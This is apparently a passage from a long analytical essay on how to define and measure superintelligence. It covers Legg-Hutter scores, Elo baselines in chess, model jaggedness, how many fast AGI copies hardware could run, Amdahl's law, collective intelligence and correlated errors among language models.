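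Even if someone could calculate the score, people might not care about it. Suppose there are only two environments, one that takes 2 bits to describe and one that takes 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, for a total of about 0.228. Agent B earns 0.7 and a perfect 1, for about 0.206. A scores higher, although it is nearly useless in the complex environment. Medicine, law and engineering resemble the complex environment more than the simple one, because they depend on many specific facts about the world.

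Genewein and colleagues reply that one could restrict the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, so they also suggest a softer version that makes such tasks more probable. One way is to change the programming language used to measure program length, since a task that needs a long program in one language may need only a short one in another. They also say they want the score as formal grounding for their continuum from AGI to ASI, with AIXI at the far end, and don't use it literally.

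The reply seems good enough for that purpose, but it doesn't help an inspector who has to say whether a particular system has crossed the line. Limiting the measure to tasks of human interest also requires someone to decide which tasks those are, which is again a choice about breadth.

### One rule and several baselines in chess

The AI Futures rule is easier to apply, at least where people have a good scale of skill. Chess has one in the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If player A has rating *R*_A and player B has *R*_B, A's expected score per game is

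*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A player who is 200 points stronger expects about 0.76, and one who is 400 points stronger about 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed factor, often 20, times the difference between the actual and the expected score. If a player rated 1,600 beats one rated 1,800, the winner expected 0.24, scored 1, and gains about 15 points.

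In round figures, the best human is rated 2,850 and the best engine 3,650, so the engine is 800 points ahead. The rule requires a lead of twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, so whether the engine meets it depends on who counts as the median professional.

| Baseline player | Assumed rating | Gap to the best human | Rating the engine needs | Verdict at 3,650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
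| Professional, grandmaster strength | 2,550 | 300 | 3,450 | Passes by 200 |
| Professional, international master strength | 2,400 | 450 | 3,750 | Fails by 100 |
| Median club player | 1,600 | 1,250 | 5,350 | Fails by 1,700 |

The AI Futures rule specifies a professional as the baseline, so using a club player is a variation on it. With a club player as the baseline, today's engines fall far short of superintelligence even at chess, where no human has a realistic chance against them. The result also depends on whether the professional is a grandmaster or an international master. Grandmaster is the highest title in chess and international master is the next one down, and many international masters earn a living from coaching. Lowering the baseline by one point raises the target by two, so a small disagreement about who counts as a professional can change whether engines qualify as superintelligent.

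These figures also mix two rating pools. The engine's rating comes from games against other engines, and the human's from games against people. Elo's formula uses only rating differences, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would leave all predictions about games between engines unchanged, but it would move every engine relative to every human. Only games between people and engines could put both pools on the same scale, and serious ones have become rare because engines beat people so reliably. If the engine's true strength on the human scale were 3,400, it would fail even with the grandmaster as the baseline. The result with the club player as the baseline is much safer, since it would take an error of 1,700 points to reverse it.

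Another problem with that baseline is that a rating of 5,350 may be impossible. At a gap of 1,700 points, the formula predicts that today's best engine would get about one draw in 9,000 games. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, and the best engines usually draw with each other from balanced positions. If they could occasionally draw against a perfect opponent, no player could be rated that far above them. A required margin can therefore be larger than the task allows.

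Most intellectual work has no rating system, and the rule doesn't say which scale to use instead, even though different scales can give different answers. Suppose the median radiologist misses 10% of tumours and the best misses 2%. The gap is 8 percentage points, and a system that was better than the best radiologist by twice that would have to miss −14%, which is impossible. If the gap is measured as a ratio instead, the best radiologist misses a fifth as many tumours as the median one. Applying that ratio twice more gives a target of 0.08%, which is very demanding but conceivable.

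### Uneven capability and the systems of late 2026

Almost every definition in the table asks for "most", "essentially all" or "virtually all" tasks. Current systems are much better at some tasks than at others, often in ways that surprise people. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris and colleagues (2026) call this unevenness jaggedness and propose a way to measure it. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of the spread of people's scores. They cut off results more than three standard deviations from the average so a single extreme score doesn't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the results across tasks.

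Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, the average human score was 6.24 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it solved 41%, against a human average of 64.2%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below average. Its jaggedness index was 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 standard deviations above average on the mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, so its index fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few for a real profile, and they offer the figures only as an illustration. The weakness on ARC-AGI-1 has also since disappeared. *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), a results page from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, lists a score of 97.5% for that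 model.

A perfect score on AIME 2025 would be only 2.5 standard deviations above the human average, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 about 1.6. A superintelligence could score no higher, so tests like these can reveal a weakness but can't demonstrate a large lead over people. The index doesn't measure the size of the lead either. It is zero for any system that leads or trails people by the same amount on every task, however large that amount is.

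Different systems tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight groups of abilities for several systems. All were relatively strong in general knowledge, language and social cognition, and relatively weak in planning actions, working out means to an end, and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight). The two highest-scoring systems were Gemini 3 models, which are older than the best systems of late 2026, so ability levels have probably risen since.

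Genewein and colleagues list several striking results from those newer systems. OpenAI published a proof that a solution to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under certain external forces. AI systems have also written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a formal language that a computer can check. One system translated the 500,000-line program Bun from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and another found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Some results are less certain, such as the "candidate" refutations of a well-known conjecture in computer science. Genewein and colleagues also report that today's models are clearly weak at continual learning, tasks with very long inputs, and robust planning.

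Morris and colleagues (2023) rate a general system by the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so outstanding results in mathematics don't make up for widespread weaknesses elsewhere. On proofs and programming, the systems of late 2026 are far above the median skilled adult, and on some problems they have done what no human had done. But unlike a new employee, who gets better at a job over months, a model changes little after training, apart from what it can keep in notes or in the current conversation. Since Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality, these systems don't seem to have clearly reached "Competent". Genewein and colleagues take the same view. A firmer ranking would need better tests, since Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing ones for learning, attention, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social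 cognition.

The fluid-flow proof, if it holds up, is the kind of result that might count as outperforming the ten-year expert group. Mathematicians had worked on such questions for decades without settling them, but they had never organised tens of thousands of experts around this one problem, so nobody knows what such a group would have achieved. The test would also require similar wins on virtually all tasks. No current system is close to being a superintelligence by this standard. Whether a very large number of copies would get closer is a separate question.

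The way a definition combines scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. A system that scores a perfect 1 on nine abilities and 0.1 on the tenth has an ordinary average of 0.91. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a weighted geometric mean of ten such scores, which multiplies them together. With equal weights, this system would get 0.79, and a zero on any ability would make the total zero. Using only the lowest score would give 0.1. The Legg-Hutter score is a weighted average, so strengths can make up for weaknesses, whereas a definition based on "virtually all" tasks allows this for only a few of them.

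Morris and colleagues (2026) expect this unevenness to last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses. They also argue that very uneven systems could transform parts of society well before any system is good at everything. For example, a system that was superhuman at the engineering side of AI research but poor at long-term planning could speed up the development of its successors without meeting any of the definitions of superintelligence in the table.

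## What more speed and more copies would add to an AGI

Some people who wanted the petition against superintelligence to cover AGI as well argued that anyone who owned an AGI could turn it into a superintelligence by adding hardware. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. An AGI does the cognitive work of one person.
2. Its owners can copy it exactly, including its memory, and can make it run faster.
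3. The available hardware would run a very large number of fast copies.
4. The work of the copies adds up.
5. An AGI running on that scale is therefore already a superintelligence.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a single AGI may be able to replace one worker, while a fleet of a million may give rise to a collective superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level instances, each sped up by orders of magnitude, and find it hard to argue that this would not be the step from AGI to ASI.

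The first premise is nearly a definition, though it leaves open how much hardware one person's work takes. Copying, speed and the number of copies are engineering matters, and existing systems provide some evidence about all three. The premise that the work adds up depends on how well groups combine what their members do, so it needs separate evidence about teams of people and of AI systems.

### What software can do that a brain can't

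Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI has because it runs on digital computers. All of them grow as computers improve.

Two of the advantages concern speed. Today's language models can take in several books within seconds, and with suitable sensors and machines a system could also act quickly on the physical world. More computing power also speeds up a system's internal processing, either because each step finishes sooner or because more steps run in parallel. A faster computer analyses a scientist's data sooner but doesn't speed up her own thinking.

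An AI system can also have far more working memory than a person, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet. However, these models still do badly on tasks with very long inputs, so having more memory doesn't guarantee using it well.

An AGI's owner could also move the software to a faster or more energy-efficient computer, perhaps while it is running, or spread its parts over several kinds of hardware.

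Lossless copying is the advantage that matters most for the argument. If an AGI spends six months learning how an insurance company handles claims, the company can save the program with everything it has learned and start five hundred copies the next morning. To get five hundred human claims handlers with the same experience, the company would have to train each one. The company can also stop the copies when there is little work and restart them later without losing anything. Current models can already be copied and paused this way, but they have less to copy because they learn so little on the job. Exact copies also have all the faults of the original, which matters if they are supposed to check each other.

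The last advantage is shared learning. Each of the five hundred copies handles different claims, and the developer can pool what they learn. If the copies are identical neural networks, one way is to use a learning algorithm to calculate, from each copy's experience, small changes to the network's numbers that would reduce its errors. The developer then averages these changes and applies the result to every copy. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* suggested a method that needs less communication. Each copy would do its ordinary work and send a few kilobytes of text to a central cluster when it came across something new or difficult. The cluster would train continually on these cases and send small updates to all the copies.

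There are limits to what copies can learn from each other's experience. Genewein and colleagues note that observing someone else's actions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make decisions. If one copy rejected a claim because of a phone call that the recording leaves out, another copy trained on that recording could learn the wrong lesson about which claims to reject.

Digital minds may also have disadvantages. In principle, analog computation could use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals whenever it deals with the physical world. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form rich inner models of the world partly because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can exchange enormous amounts of data may not need such models and so may not develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI models trained on human writing seem to pick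 up human abstractions at least to some degree, though the researchers are unsure whether this is enough.

### Speed superintelligence

To one of Bostrom's speed superintelligences running a thousand times faster than a human mind, an hour-long meeting would feel about six weeks long. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that such a mind might cope with the slowness of the outside world by being tiny or living in a virtual world.

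Digital hardware could be much faster than neurons, but thinking would not speed up by the same ratio. According to the same notes, Bostrom's book estimates that digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons and could exchange signals about two million times faster. However, a current language model needs hundreds of billions of operations to produce a single token, which is a word or a piece of one.

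In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a much lower figure based on existing systems. He estimated that AI was 10 to 100 times as fast as people, because a model could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Most people take around two minutes to read a 500-word page and more than ten to type one, so the range is reasonable for reading and writing. Amodei added that larger models tend to run more slowly and better chips speed them up, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

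The advantage looks smaller on harder work, because models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GPT-5, a model from 2025, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. One copy generating all those tokens at 50 a second would need between 33 minutes and five and a half hours. The true times were probably shorter, since some of the tokens would be text the model only had to read, which it can process all at once. Still, a system that writes a hundred times faster than a programmer can finish the program only a little sooner, or even later.

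Adding hardware speeds up a single copy only to a limited extent. A language model produces its tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. Developers can split the calculation for each token among more chips, but the chips then have to exchange results. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, another LessWrong post, identifies this communication as the main limit on speed. Past a certain point, adding chips mostly lets developers run more copies.

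Greater speed is usually more useful than additional copies. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. It suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, because it can do each member's job in turn and spends no time on communication. A possible exception is a group whose members have different knowledge and approaches, although one fast mind might try several approaches one after another.

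### How many copies the hardware would run

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained an AGI would own enough hardware to run a great many copies. The number of copies can be calculated from three quantities: *N*, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network); *D*, the number of tokens in the training data; and *T*, the length of the training run in seconds.

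To generate a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2*N* operations. Training needs those operations too, plus about twice as many to work out how each parameter should change. That comes to 6*N* operations per token, or 6*ND* for the whole run. A cluster that finished the run in *T* seconds therefore does 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. Dividing by the cost of generating one token gives

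(6*ND*/*T*) / (2*N*) = 3*D*/*T* tokens per second.

The number of copies a company can run on its training cluster doesn't depend on the model's size. A larger model needs more computing power to run, but training it on the same data in the same time also takes a proportionally larger cluster.

Suppose the training data is 30 trillion tokens, about double what *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* gives for Meta's Llama 3. Suppose the run takes 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, which *Counting AGIs*, a review of earlier estimates, calls a common duration. The cluster can then generate 3*D*/*T*, or about 10 million, tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that humans think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. If each copy generates 10 tokens a second, slightly faster than human thinking, the cluster can run about a million copies.

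*Counting AGIs* describes a similar calculation for GPT-4 by the researcher Tom Davidson. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, so the hardware could do about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so Davidson inferred about 500 billion parameters from a rule of thumb that training should use about 20 tokens per parameter. Each token would then take about 10¹² operations, so the hardware could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies running at 10 tokens a second each. He expected the number of copies to rise tenfold with each new generation of model because he assumed that each generation would train on ten times as much data.

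These calculations leave out several things that would reduce the number of copies. Chips often generate text well below their full speed because they wait for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes that chips running models achieve 5% to 30% of their peak. If a cluster ran at 40% of its peak in training and 10% when generating text, the million copies would fall to 250,000. Each copy also needs memory for whatever it is working on, so a copy with a thousand-page file open uses more of the hardware than one answering a short question.

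Other omissions would raise the number. Companies have more hardware than the cluster they used for one training run. Genewein and colleagues also report that later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much computing power as the initial training on text, or more. The formula counts only the initial training, so it may underestimate the size of the cluster.

The largest uncertainty is whether 10 tokens a second amounts to one person's work. GPT-5's record on the hour-long software tasks implies 28 to 280 tokens per second of human work. At that rate, 10 million tokens a second would equal only about 36,000 to 360,000 people. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* gives a reason to expect something similar from the first systems that match human researchers. Computers can produce so many tokens that AI would overtake people in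 total research output while each token was still worth less than a second of an expert's thought. The systems would make up the difference by thinking for a long time, dividing problems into small pieces, or producing many solutions and choosing the best.

The first premise leaves open how many runs it takes to do one person's work. If it takes a thousand cooperating runs, then a million runs amount to a thousand people. In that case, the owners have already used part of the advantage of numbers to reach AGI, and it should not be counted again. The post acknowledges that its reasoning depends on quantity being able to substitute for intelligence. If it can't, AI would contribute little until single copies became good enough, and the full million would then be available almost at once.

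### Published estimates and how fast they grow

Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's hardware could match in about September 2025, on tasks that AI could already do. It first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day. The hardware OpenAI used for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, could generate between 10 and 100 trillion, while usage figures suggested about 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion a day, or about 220 million a second, which is over twenty times the result of the cluster calculation above.

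Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens make up a working day. Human thinking speed gives about 240,000 tokens, which implies 80 million workers. The software tasks give 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods produced a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method divides the available computing power by that of a human brain, which researchers often put at 10¹⁵ operations a second. For the same hardware, it gives only about 100,000 workers.

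| Estimate | Hardware | What counts as one copy or worker | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | One training cluster | 10 tokens a second | 1 million |
| Davidson, reported in *Counting AGIs* | The cluster that trained GPT-4 | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| Epoch AI, for late 2025 | OpenAI's hardware for running models | One person's working day | 7 million |
| Amodei, for about 2027 | One training cluster | A copy at 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions |

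Epoch AI did not mean that GPT-5 could take over 7 million jobs, since there was much it couldn't do. The world's workforce is also several hundred times larger, but 7 million is very large compared with the number of people working in any one field. Epoch AI guessed that the leading AI companies together had around 10,000 employees, so even the low end of its interval would be forty times as many.

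Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing tenfold a year. If that continued and all of the growth went into running more copies of the same AGI, a million copies would become 10 billion after four years, more than the number of people alive. If spending on hardware stopped growing, they estimate that the cost of running a fixed amount of AI work would still fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the same money that ran a million copies would run about 250 million after four years, and the copies would outnumber people after six or seven years.

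Developers would probably use some of the growth in computing power to train bigger models instead of running more copies. *Counting AGIs* projects that electricity will limit the largest training run in 2030 to 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations. If developers still used 20 tokens per parameter and trained for 100 days, the formula gives about 28 million copies at 10 tokens a second. At that ratio of tokens to parameters, a hundredfold increase in the computing power for training produces ten times as many copies of a model ten times as large. Genewein and colleagues also point out that competition could use up much of the growth. If attackers and defenders in cybersecurity both run ten times as many copies, neither side gains much of an advantage.

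The premise about hardware therefore looks fairly secure, even though nobody knows the number of copies to within a factor of a hundred. Genewein and colleagues give their group of experts ten years, in which twenty thousand people would put in 200,000 working years. A million copies running day and night at human pace would put in over 4 million working years in one year, because a year has more than four times as many hours as most people work. Just 36,000 copies would put in about 160,000 in the same year. But an hour from a copy as able as the median person may be worth much less than an hour from an expert.

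### Amdahl's law

A fast mind does not make everything around it fast. A chemist who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for the reaction to finish. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers in 1967, and engineers now call the rule Amdahl's law. If a fixed share *f* of a task can't go any faster, and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

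1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including 10 days of waiting for laboratory results that nobody can speed up. A mind a hundred times faster does the other 90 days' work in 0.9 days. The project then takes 10.9 days, which is about 9.2 times faster, and even an infinitely fast mind would need 10 days.

| Share of the project that can't go faster | Mind 10 times faster | Mind 100 times faster | Infinitely fast mind |
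|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Under the definition that Genewein and colleagues use, an ASI has about one year to do what takes the experts ten. If a tenth of the experts' decade was unavoidable waiting, a system that thinks a hundred times faster would spend a year waiting and another 33 days thinking, so it would just miss the target. It would meet the target only if waiting made up no more than one eleventh of the decade. Genewein and colleagues offer the factor of ten only as a rough figure, so missing it by a month wouldn't disqualify a system. But if half the decade was waiting, the same system would need just over five years.

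The law also applies to extra copies, but the fixed share is larger for them because it includes all the thinking in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose the 100-day project consists of 10 days of waiting, 40 days of step-by-step reasoning, and 50 days of work that a team could divide up. A thousand copies at human speed would finish the divisible part in about an hour but still need 50 days for the rest, so they would only halve the total time. A single copy at a hundred times human speed would take 10.9 days, and a thousand copies at that speed would take 10.4.

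This limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many projects can run at once. Amodei relied on this difference in his predictions about biology. Experiments take a certain amount of time, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce, so he was very sceptical that AI could achieve a hundred years of progress in one year. But he thought that many discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so large numbers of copies could pursue them in parallel. He guessed that powerful AI could make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which is again a factor of about ten.

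The fixed share can also change. A faster researcher might need fewer experiments by choosing better ones, run ten at once instead of one after another, or replace some with simulations. A calculation based on how people organise the work today would then be too pessimistic. It could also be too optimistic. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital researchers would have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments, and that factories would still have to make better AI chips. The waiting would then increase as the research advanced.

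### Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

The best-known description of an AI system that is fast and runs as many copies is Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he introduced in 2024 and repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He prefers the term "powerful AI" because he finds "AGI" imprecise and full of science-fiction associations.

The model he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything a person could do through a computer, such as use the internet, order materials or direct experiments, and it can work on a task alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it has to wait for the physical world or for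 other software. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or work together as people do.

To explain the dangers, Amodei asks his readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, all of them much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. This country could take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries took. The figure of 50 million is illustrative, but it fits his other figures, since a few million copies at ten times human speed do as much work as a few tens of millions of people. Fortune (2026) paraphrased this as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Knowledge is probably the least important part of the comparison, because one copy would already have most of it and the others would mainly add working time.

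The copies argument starts from a system as able as one ordinary person and holds that speed and numbers alone could make it superintelligent. Amodei's country starts from much greater ability. Each of its geniuses is already better than the best people in most fields, which is close to what Keep the Future Human calls full AGI. That chapter's "bare baseline" for superintelligence is similar, with many such systems running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating excellently. Someone who finds Amodei's country obviously superintelligent may therefore be responding to the word "geniuses". A fairer test of the copies argument would be a country of 50 million people of average ability who never sleep and think ten times faster than everyone else. They could do an enormous amount of office work, but it is much less obvious that they would come up with general relativity.

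Others think the picture is too modest. A commenter in an online discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei seems to assume five to ten years in which the world has about a million AIs, a bit smarter than the smartest people and perhaps a hundred times faster. The commenter expected AIs to become radically smarter, faster and more numerous in that time. Amodei had addressed part of this in a footnote to the essay, where he wrote that AI would probably help build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine because things other than intelligence would limit it.

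The comparison with a country is also imperfect because copies of one model start out with the same knowledge and the same blind spots. Fifty million people have had different teachers and jobs, and have made different mistakes, so some will notice what others miss. Amodei allows for some variety among copies, since developers might fine-tune different groups for different tasks, but fifty specialists trained from one model may still have much more in common than fifty people do.

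## Whether many copies add up to a collective superintelligence

A million copies of an AGI could work a huge number of hours, but together they wouldn't necessarily be able to do things that no person or organisation can do now. That depends on how much each copy's work adds to the combined result. Every copy adds something if each translates a different manual, but if they all answer the same question and make the same mistake, the extra copies add nothing to the first one's answer.

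### Companies, sciences and other groups

Groups of people can achieve more than one person can. No engineer could design, build and test an airliner alone, even in several lifetimes. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because all of them have abilities that people lack on their own.

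One of Weyl's examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. A car company can't teach every worker on the line everything about making a car, so it has to guess which information matters most for each job. Workers who received that information became better at improving their own step, so the company grew more capable without hiring anyone or making anyone cleverer.

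Bostrom's 2014 book defines collective superintelligence more strictly, as a group that vastly outperforms every existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A car company doesn't qualify, because it doesn't vastly outperform all other organisations and is no good at proving theorems. The comparison is with whatever exists at the time, so a group could qualify in one period and not in another. Bostrom allowed that humanity today, which is at least a thousand times more numerous than in the Ice Age, might approach superintelligence by Ice Age standards. He and Weyl could agree on everything that companies can do and still disagree about whether they are superintelligent, since Weyl compares a group with one of its members and Bostrom compares it with other groups. Bostrom's comparison is more useful here, because the world already has companies and the question is what a fleet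 of AGIs would add.

Organisations also think slowly. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of the American retailer Target. An employee can react at once, but no faster than someone whose own gum was stolen. Any intelligence the company adds went into its procedures months or years earlier.

Adding people to a group doesn't always help much. A commenter on the same notes pointed out that Europe in 1700 had fewer than 200 million people and a tiny fraction of today's intellectuals, yet still had Newton. The commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The commenter blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't absorb or even notice most of what others publish. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene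 (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), replied that the easy discoveries were gone. The first prize-winning graphene experiments needed little more than a few wires, but publishable ones soon needed delicate stacks of several materials. This second commenter doubted that science could shrink to its size in 1700 and keep up today's pace.

If organisation is the main limit, well-organised copies could achieve far more than the same number of human scientists. But if discoveries get harder, even a perfect organisation needs more and more workers. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, or growth of roughly 7% a year over four decades. The number of copies could probably grow much faster than that, so harder problems alone wouldn't cancel out the benefit of the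 extra workers.

### Three kinds of task

How much a group gains from its size depends on the task. Some tasks split into independent parts. For example, a million copies can check a million tax returns in the time one copy needs to check one. Bostrom expected collective superintelligence to be especially good at this kind of work.

On other tasks, such as solving a riddle, a group does as well as its best member if the others can recognise a good answer. Large human groups have an advantage here because people differ in ability. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people chosen at random will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Exact copies all have the same ability, so one outperforms the others only by chance. A million copies of a median AGI would therefore lack the outstanding mathematicians found among a million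 people of mixed ability.

Some tasks consist of steps that have to happen in order. Amdahl's law limits how much extra copies can speed up these tasks, though the copies can still check a step or explore alternatives to it.

A 1999 chess game shows what can happen when many weaker players face one strong one. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, played over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team had a day to choose each move by vote, with advice from four strong young players and an online forum for sharing analysis. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

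Voting couldn't add the players' strengths together, because 50,000 people who can each see five moves ahead don't see any further by counting votes. But the World team made the game very difficult for Kasparov, who said he had put more effort into it than into any other. Irina Krush, one of the young advisers, gathered and organised the best analysis from the forum, which helped the team play much better than most of its members could have done alone. Good organisation and enormous numbers still did not make up for the difference in skill, though this was only one game, and volunteers who come and go are harder to organise than copies of a program.

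### Many attempts at the same problem

When a problem doesn't split into parts, every copy can still make its own attempt at the whole thing. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
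|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | Over 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% | Almost certain |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A million copies of an AGI would probably solve a problem that a single copy would almost never solve. But adding copies doesn't help if each one has no chance of solving the problem, and there may be problems like that.

In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues had an open model make repeated attempts to fix reported problems from real software projects. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each. When it made 250 attempts at each problem, at least one worked for 56% of them, more than stronger models had fixed with one attempt. Automatic tests showed which attempts had worked. On tasks without such tests, the researchers had to pick an answer in other ways, such as by majority vote, and the results stopped improving after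 at most a few hundred attempts.

The formula gives the chance that at least one of the attempts is correct, but someone still has to find the correct one. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the people checking accept every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, they will accept on average one right answer and about ten wrong ones. Out of a million, they will accept about 1,000 right answers and 10,000 wrong ones, so an accepted answer still has only a one in eleven chance of being right. A better check would raise that chance, but more copies don't. Checking is nearly perfect for proofs written in a formal language, but there is hardly any way to check advice on economic policy.

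A test of 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law shows how much a group's accuracy can depend on how its answers are checked. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a perfect judge choosing among their answers would have beaten every model. But if each question had four options, 15 people guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so the paper is too generous in concluding that the group "knows" the answer.

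### Copies that make the same mistakes

The vote on Colombian law did badly because the models shared many of their errors. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

Voting works best when people make different mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. That falls to 60% if all 101 think exactly alike.

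Most groups lie somewhere in between. Let *n* members each estimate some quantity. Their errors average zero, each has variance *σ*² (the average squared error), and any two have correlation *r*. The variance of the group's average is then

*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent estimates has variance *σ*²/*m*. The group is therefore as accurate as *m* independent members when

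*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The statistician Leslie Kish used this correction for surveys in 1965, because people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applied it to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks. The table gives the effective number of members for groups of different sizes.

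| Correlation between errors | 10 members | 1,000 members | 1 million members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a million or even a billion copies count as only about 3.3 independent ones, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*. This limit applies only when the copies answer the same question and someone combines the answers. A million copies working on a million different tax returns still do a million copies' worth of work, but because their errors are correlated, the copies will repeat any misunderstanding of a deduction on every return that includes it.

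The last row of the table is based on real measurements from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the correlation. The same paper puts the usual correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so even a very large human crowd is worth only three to ten independent forecasters.

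Even different models tend to make the same mistakes, though they might be expected to differ more than copies of one model do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers that 71 models on one public leaderboard gave to about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

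Part of this agreement may come from the tests. When strong models all reject the official answer, that answer is sometimes wrong, and some wrong options are so tempting that people would choose them too. Neither explanation helps someone who wants to use one model to catch another's mistakes, because the tempting errors are the ones that most need catching.

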